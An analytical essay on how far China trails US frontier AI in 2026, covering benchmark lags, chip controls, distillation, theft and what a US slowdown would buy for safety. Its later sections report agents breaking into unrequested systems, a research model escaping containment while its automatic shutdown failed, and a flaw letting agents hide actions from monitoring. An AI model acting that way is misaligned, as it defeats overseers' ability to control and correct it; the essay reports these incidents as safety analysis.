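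### Measurements in 2026

The usual way to measure the raw lead is to find how long ago one of the leader's models first scored as high on a set of tests as the follower's best model does now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

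A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But customers had been able to use the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the lag at launch was 52 days. The previous version, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model beat K3 in the meantime, the lag had grown to about six months by the day before K3.1 Pro appeared, so somebody measuring the American lead in October could have got six months or less than two, depending on the week.

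The research group Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found a lag of four months on its own index, which combines many tests. Its standard for catching up is lenient, because an open-weight model has to beat the older closed model in only 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

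Governments have tended to find larger gaps. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a DeepSeek model in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model almost seven months older.

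Later results on hacking are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind as of October. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe its strengths as similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. In the newest test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

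### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026, shows how much depends on the test. Estimates of how far it trailed the frontier include:

- 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart of open-weight releases
- 3 to 6 months in DeepSeek's own technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*
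- 5 months on the short hacking tasks set by AISI
- more than 7 months on the same institute's simulated networks, where it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not itself at the frontier in hacking
- 8 months on CAISI's combined measure.

One reason for the spread is that developers can train their models for well-known tests, either deliberately or by failing to remove the questions from their training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, checks for this by separating public tests from private ones, whose questions are secret. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. As of spring 2026, the lag was four to six months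 on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Restricting the analysis to Chinese models made almost no difference. If Chinese developers train for public tests more than American developers do, those tests understate the American lead.

The private tests have faults that can instead exaggerate the American lead, so the eight-to-ten-month figure is probably too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and technical problems at those companies can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had some access to one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have raised the scores of closed models. Testers also run more closed models, so one may reach a given score early by luck.

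An average score can also conceal how often a model fails at things it can usually do. Such failures matter more in long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 32-step task 72% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it only 38% of the time. Two models could therefore look nearly equal on short questions but differ greatly in what they can do unsupervised. This may be why the British institute found a larger gap on its simulated networks than on its short tasks, although it tested few networks and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or persistence. If Chinese models are less reliable, ordinary benchmarks understate the American lead.

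The size of the lead also depends on which ability is tested. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% on hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Tests of hacking and long unsupervised work are better guides to existential risk than a text ranking, because an AI system would need both abilities to escape control or automate research.

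All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released publicly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so a ranking of public models would have missed it. Leaving out such models makes the American lead look too small if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, which is likely but hard to check. Comparing open-weight with closed models makes the lead look too large, because some Chinese models are closed too. Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. If so, open-weight releases will become a worse guide to China's best models.

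Given these biases, the figures of two or three months probably understate the relevant lead. The AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months fits the harder tests reasonably well. But nobody outside the companies has compared the strongest internal models on each side, which are the ones that would drive a takeoff.

### The trend since 2024

The lead has shown no steady trend since 2024. On Artificial Analysis' general index, the lag of open-weight models peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. In the LessWrong analysis, by contrast, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The peak on the index and the low point in the LessWrong analysis are only a month apart, which shows how much a single release can change these estimates.

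Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In hacking, the British institute found that the lag shrank from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in 2026. Raschka measured lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Llama is made by Meta, an American company, so the Llama figure does not measure the gap with China.

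The evidence since the summer is mixed. She Zongming (2026), writing for the Chinese news site iFeng, reports that more than two months passed without a major Chinese flagship release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

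Measuring the lead in months may also understate it when the frontier accelerates. On the index that Raschka used, the best score rose by roughly 14 points between early June and the start of September, and by about 31 in the next three months. K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind on 3 December. A follower advancing at the summer's pace would need about six months to gain the 31 points that the leader gained in three. This calculation is rough because the points may not be evenly spaced, but it illustrates why a lag measured by looking back does not show how long catching up will take.

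### Gaps between the American companies

If one American company slows alone, the gap between it and the other American companies matters more than the gap between it and China, and the gap between the American companies is small. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points in February and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had 157.7 two weeks later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2 in mid-April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 a week after that. The three companies' best models were within about three points of each other, which is about two months of progress, since Epoch AI equates eight points with a lag of four to six months. The margins of error are larger than these differences, so the scores do not establish which company was ahead.

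The order had changed by October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the OpenAI and Google models that Willison lists, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both scored 53. Willison ranks Kimi second and She Zongming ranks it fourth, but either ranking puts it at least level with some of the leading American models. A company that paused alone in such a month might lose its place to a Chinese competitor as well as to American ones, at least on public tests.

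These figures fit Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading company could pause for a few weeks and keep its lead, or lose it only briefly. A pause of three months or more would probably put it behind at least one domestic competitor, unless its unreleased models were much further ahead than its public ones.

### The gap in chips

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that the US had a tenfold advantage in computing power, which he equated with one or two years of progress. The measured lead in models is shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, including by learning from American models.

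Chinese developers can do a lot with little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored within two points of it. Chinese models can also be very cheap to run. The British institute calculated that one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

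American export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. China cannot easily replace either, because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans that Anthropic cites. Google and Amazon also make chips, which widens the gap. Stricter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry, according to another study that Anthropic cites.

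How much the controls achieve depends on enforcement. Alexander reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, mainly through Singapore and Malaysia, it would add 10 times as much. If the US allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced chips to China, it would add about twice as much.

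To see what this does to the total, suppose that the US starts with 10 units and China with 1, and that the US adds another 10 over the year:

| Chinese access to American chips | China adds | American advantage at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 0.3 units | 15 to 1 |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 1 unit | 10 to 1 |
| Legal sales | 5 units | 3.3 to 1 |

One year of legal sales would therefore undo most of the advantage. Anthropic and Alexander both favour tighter controls, and Anthropic would gain commercially from them, but American chips make up much of China's supply regardless of either's motives.

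A lead in chips can outlast a lead in models because a leaked method can be copied in minutes, while a chip industry takes years to build. Alexander says China itself expects to need about ten years to catch up. More computing power also helps a company develop new methods, because it can run more experiments. This matters more as AI systems take over research, because the number of these systems a company can run depends on how many chips it has.

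During a slowdown, the US could lose its lead in models but keep most of its lead in chips, as long as companies went on building data centres and the export controls held. It could advance faster than China when it resumed development, as it does after the pause in Gan's simulation. But the chips would not protect it from whatever China did with a better model in the meantime.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

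Alexander's estimate that safety rules would affect the race by 1% or 2% concerns laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. He guessed that a large company might spend $25 million on the testing, about a thousandth of the cost of training a future model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on chip locations.

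These percentages are additions to the cost of training, not shares of the lead. By his reckoning they would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to 9.8-fold. If a factor of ten is worth one to two years, and each equal multiple is worth an equal amount of time, the loss is

log₁₀(10/9.8) × 12 to 24 months,

which is three to six days. Even if the rules cost ten times as much and added 20% to training costs, the loss would be only one to two months. The estimate is rough and dates from before the 2026 proposals, but it is hard to see how rules of this kind could hand China the lead.

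Alexander's estimate does not cover a pause. He estimated the cost of laws that let developers train the next model as soon as they can pay for it, which a pause would forbid. Each month of a complete halt gives China a month to catch up, however little the halt costs in money. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help with research is closer to a pause, because it delays developers.

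### How long a slowdown the lead could support

If the US halted completely and China kept up its pace, China would catch up in about the length of the raw lead. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, it would take about twice as long. A three-month lead would therefore last three to six months, a six-month lead six to twelve, and an eight-month lead eight to sixteen. If the US slowed to half speed instead, it could stay ahead for at least twice the length of the raw lead.

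By most of the measurements, the US could therefore probably halt for about three months, or work at half speed for about six, and keep its lead, though a lead of only three months might be gone by the end. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for how long a complete halt could last before China caught up, but planning to use all of it would be risky. The US could halt for a year without China catching up only if its lead is near the middle of the measured range and China slows to half its pace when there are no new American models.

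The uncertainty in the size of the American lead is about as large as the lead itself, mostly because of unreleased models. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro may have cut the measured gap by four months in a day. If a government waited for such a release before letting its developers speed up again, it could already have lost most of its lead.

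## How much rivals depend on American progress

How long the US could safely halt depends largely on how much the halt would slow Chinese progress without any agreement. *America First*, a commentary written soon after the July open letter, considers the extreme case in which Chinese progress simply follows American progress. The US could then slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own, without a treaty.

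A company can copy American models without depending on them much, though, because its dependence is how much slower it would be without American help. A Chinese company might train its models on a million answers from Claude but lose only a few weeks if it had to pay human experts to write the answers instead.

### What distillation can transfer

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives an early example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could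 leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Companies have since done this on a much larger scale. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting even more in six weeks, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Applied to all four companies, his estimate gives these totals:

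| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data is most useful. Lambert thinks the larger amounts could meaningfully improve a model but that DeepSeek's was negligible. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently valued having the newest one.

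In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a massive scale (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), and its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use (*China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and the number of exchanges with American models does not show how much distillation improved the Chinese ones.

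Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Some of its best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into smaller models from Alibaba. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3%, the largest distilled model 94.3% and the smallest 83.9%. The smallest model fell much further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions, where the scores were 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

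If ten times more compute is worth one to two years of progress, as Scott Alexander assumed, a threefold saving is worth roughly 6 to 11 months. That is at least as long as the whole American lead. But Chinese developers would keep this benefit if America halted, because they could go on distilling existing models. They would lose only the extra benefit of distilling newer ones.

Rivals may not need the newest American models to train their own. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that in pretraining, weaker models can improve stronger ones, and that making the teacher stronger can make the student worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which better teachers help a student of fixed size up to a point and then harm it. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that the leading open projects have struggled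 to use the strongest models as teachers and often do best with a smaller one.

Distillation also transfers some things better than others. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports a controlled test of a method that trains a student model on its own attempts, using the teacher's scoring of them. The test used several teachers made from the same small model, including one trained on extra facts and another trained to combine known facts in a new way. The first answered every question about the extra facts but solved only 0.6% of the new problems, while the second solved all the new problems but had learned none of the extra facts. Students picked up the new skill from their teachers but not the extra facts. This method normally requires the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which American companies do not reveal. The result is therefore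 a better guide to what Chinese developers can learn from one another's open models than to what they can learn from Claude.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says that distilled answers mainly get a model started in a new field, and that it then needs a great deal of reinforcement learning. The model has to make its own attempts at the tasks, so another company's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from someone who distils models at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. The hard parts are building good tasks and reliable checks, and China has plenty of experts who could write the initial examples, though at a higher cost. A US official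 told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but the technical evidence better supports the view of two people familiar with Chinese developers, who said it was one factor among several.

### Publication, staff and the power of example

Some American knowledge reaches China without anyone breaking a rule. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even limited information can help rivals catch up. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

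Copying a published method still takes time and compute. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a new method immediately might need another three months to train a model with it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they cannot simply copy American methods. A slowdown might even lead to more published research if it required American companies to publish their safety work. The AI Futures Project would let them withhold code that revealed a model's architecture, and thinks publishing all AI research is less attractive if the US acts alone than under an international deal.

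Staff moving between the two countries probably helps the US more than China. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A long pause could weaken this advantage if ambitious researchers left for countries where they could still work on stronger models, but this is speculation.

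An American success also shows competitors what is worth trying. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked in September 2024, but the model showed that letting an AI reason at length before answering could greatly improve its abilities. Arbel and Tokson describe how competitors then redirected their efforts toward a goal they knew was achievable, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

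A halt would stop American labs from setting new examples, but Chinese developers would still know about the existing ones. Anthropic has already said that its models write most of its code, so any competitor knows that automating much of AI research is a realistic aim.

### Theft

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the finished model without training it, even if the company had never released it. Stolen algorithms would be less immediately useful but would help China train its next models. Arbel and Tokson mention one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and think others may have gone undetected. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed espionage, economic theft and distillation among the ways Chinese companies and state-backed operatives acquire American AI.

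There is little public evidence that China has obtained frontier model weights. Such thefts may be rare, or victims may not have noticed or disclosed them. Either way, the past is a poor guide to future theft, because a model that could automate AI research would be a far more valuable target than any earlier one.

### What Chinese developers contribute themselves

Ideas also flow from China to the US. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1 came out. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and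 Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that other prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

This flow of knowledge makes losing the lead somewhat less harmful. In Gan's simulation, the leader learns nothing from the follower, and a follower that overtakes the leader has nobody left to copy. In reality, American developers could learn from a Chinese leader that published its weights, though much less from one that kept its best models private.

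Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers could advance without American help. For its paper on R1, DeepSeek trained one version to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples from another model. This worked, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. There was still some American influence, since the underlying model, V3, repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in July, and Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced it.

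Some Chinese companies probably depend on American progress more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. But scarce compute limits original research. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips, produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. It considers Chinese developers unlikely to find new methods much faster than American ones.

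A distilled model can overtake the model it was distilled from if its developer adds enough training of its own. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because the company had distilled Opus into it so well. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" because they distil American models, but distillation does not rule that out.

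### Why 81% is not a measurement

In Gan's simulation, diffusion provides 81% of China's initial progress. Gan calls this figure "model-implied rather than directly measured". It follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the raw lead and the catch-up time. The catch-up estimate already assumed that China copies a great deal, so citing the 81% as evidence of copying would be circular.

The result is also sensitive to the catch-up time. With a raw lead of six months, Gan's simpler formula gives a diffusion share of 80% if catching up takes 12 months, 58% if it takes nine, and about 27% if it takes seven.

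Compute provides a rough check on the 81% figure, which implies that China's own research runs at 13% of the American speed at the same level of capability. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so an American developer would slow to 13% of its usual speed with about one fifty-eighth of its research compute. China's compute disadvantage seems smaller than that. With a tenth of the American compute, its own research would run at about 32% of the American speed. Some Chinese companies have less than a tenth; MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, together spent under a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. But even with a twentieth, the speed would be 22%.

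Interpolating between Gan's results for stronger and weaker followers gives a diffusion share of roughly 55% to 70% at these speeds, and a catch-up time of about eight and a half to ten months. Both estimates assume that Chinese researchers are as good as American ones and that the square-root rule is correct. They suggest that China would slow down noticeably if the US stopped, but not enough for the US to pause safely for a year with a six-month lead.

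### The missing measure

*America First* identifies the figure that would help most, the share of a new Chinese model's abilities that comes from public American models. Benchmark scores alone cannot provide it, as SCSP acknowledges, because they do not distinguish copied progress from independent progress. For judging a slowdown, the best version of this figure would measure how much longer the Chinese developer would have needed without American help, including time spent finding substitutes.

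An experiment could partly measure how much rivals depend on American progress. A developer with a fully open training process could train several copies of the same base model, each on answers from a different source, such as new American models, older American models, Chinese models or human experts, and then give every copy the same reinforcement learning. The developer could then convert the differences in their scores on private tests into months of progress. A small experiment might not predict what happens at the frontier, but it would provide much better evidence than counting tokens.

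American companies could also use their records to check whether distillation improved a rival's model. Anthropic knows that MiniMax mostly sought skill at programming and using tools. If MiniMax's next model improved much more in those areas than in others, and models from companies that distilled less did not, distillation would be a likely cause.

Chinese developers had little opportunity to distil Claude Mythos Preview because only selected partners could use it, yet GLM-5.3 trailed it in hacking by no more than the usual gap. This suggests that access to a particular model matters less than the US agencies imply. But this is only one case, and GLM's developers may have learned from other American models in the meantime.

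### Withholding models and protecting them

American companies could slow diffusion without slowing their research by keeping their strongest models private. *America First* suggests that this could hold back capabilities elsewhere while preserving the American lead. It would reduce distillation and, if the companies also kept quiet about their results, give competitors fewer examples to follow, although the private models would be the most valuable ones to steal. But it would not slow the frontier inside the companies, where a takeoff would happen. Researchers would have no more time to understand each system before using it to build the next, and a system that escaped from its developer would be dangerous even if customers had never used it.

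If companies paused training and spent all their compute on customers, their internal models would stop advancing, but rivals could still distill the models being served. A government that wanted both more time and less copying would have to limit training and restrict access to the strongest existing models, which would cost the companies revenue.

Better security could make a slowdown last longer, but how much longer depends on the same unknown share. In Gan's simpler formula, the benefit of a small cut in diffusion is proportional to the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a raw lead of six months, reducing the rate of diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months if the catch-up time is 12 months, but only about 0.3 months if it is nine. If China barely depends on American progress, stopping the copying would add almost no time.

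Distillation would be hard to stop. A congressional investigation found that Chinese companies kept their access through proxies and resellers after American developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Lambert thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would achieve far more.

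Weights are easier to protect in principle, because a company can sell access to a model without giving customers a copy of them. Protecting them would matter even if Chinese developers had made all their progress so far themselves, because a single theft near the end of a slowdown could wipe out the remaining lead overnight.

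## What extra time buys for safety

Even if China could neither copy nor steal American AI, a US lead would reduce the risk only if American developers used the extra time to make their AI safer. Their short pauses in 2026 give some evidence of how they would use it, which is more encouraging about security than about alignment.

### The gap between capabilities and safety

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any later stage of training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, fitted a trend to the results, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early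 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year after it.

AI as a whole has probably not accelerated that much. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which produced much of OpenAI's earlier progress. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Loss also hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Two broader measures of capability show no break in trend in 2026. METR tentatively attributes the gap between loss and capability to differences in how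 well models use extra output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

There is no comparable curve for safety. The closest is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how well the company can oversee its own agents. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon's warning in September, added that there was still no plan for aligning a superintelligence and no clear sign that researchers were on course to find one. Today's weaker systems already act against instructions. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during 2026 agents from several companies broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and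 that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### What past delays achieved

Before 2026, companies mostly delayed releases rather than research. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. The work made misuse harder, but researchers could still develop stronger models in the meantime.

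The restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a similar delay. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. They had only a few months to do this. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar hacking abilities about five months after the April announcement.

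Finding flaws was also much easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public record, the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. The head start made some software safer, but most of the flaws in the record apparently remained unfixed when it ended.

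OpenAI's two pauses are better evidence about a slowdown, because they stopped training. The first followed the July break-in and test results on 7 August, after which OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer (Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026)). Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)).

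OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and to attack them to find weaknesses. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. The monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any suspicious activity, according to Liu (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

On 20 September, another research model escaped a restricted environment. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The August pause had probably improved detection, but OpenAI still could not reliably contain a model or switch it off.

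OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. It barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work helped outsiders too. OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training.

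So even a pause of a week or two can allow real security improvements, because engineers can recognise a breach, test for one and usually repair the cause. Alignment is much harder to improve that quickly, because nobody knows how to check that a model more capable than its testers has the aims they intended. Outsiders also have to take some of the security gains on trust. In a separate review, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

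### How much companies spend on safety, and what they get for it

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). That estimate covers one week at one company and excludes the compute used to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research takes 66% of a company's total compute. If Anthropic divided its compute similarly, safety work would use about 4% of the total, and reaching the 25% in the AI Futures Project's proposal would require a sixfold increase. That would produce less than six times the results, because good researchers and good ideas are also scarce.

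Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, but AI can clearly speed some of it up. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a project at Anthropic in which AI models and two human researchers proposed and tested hypotheses on the same open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days, the models achieved a 97% improvement and the humans 23%. The result is impressive, but it came on a problem where a score shows whether an idea has worked. IFP says AI's progress on checkable problems might not carry over to messier ones. For example, it is very hard to check whether a model behaves well only because it expects a test.

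The parts of the work that AI cannot do limit the overall gain. If AI does a share *a* of the research *r* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*r*)

times as fast. With *r* at 10, automating half the work makes research 1.8 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast. Capability research has an advantage here, because loss and test scores quickly tell an AI researcher whether an idea has worked. Unless companies deliberately direct AI labour towards safety, automation will probably widen the gap between the two.

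### Whether safety research has to wait for stronger models

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models might be nearly as poor a guide to superintelligence, and if so, a delay now would also achieve little.

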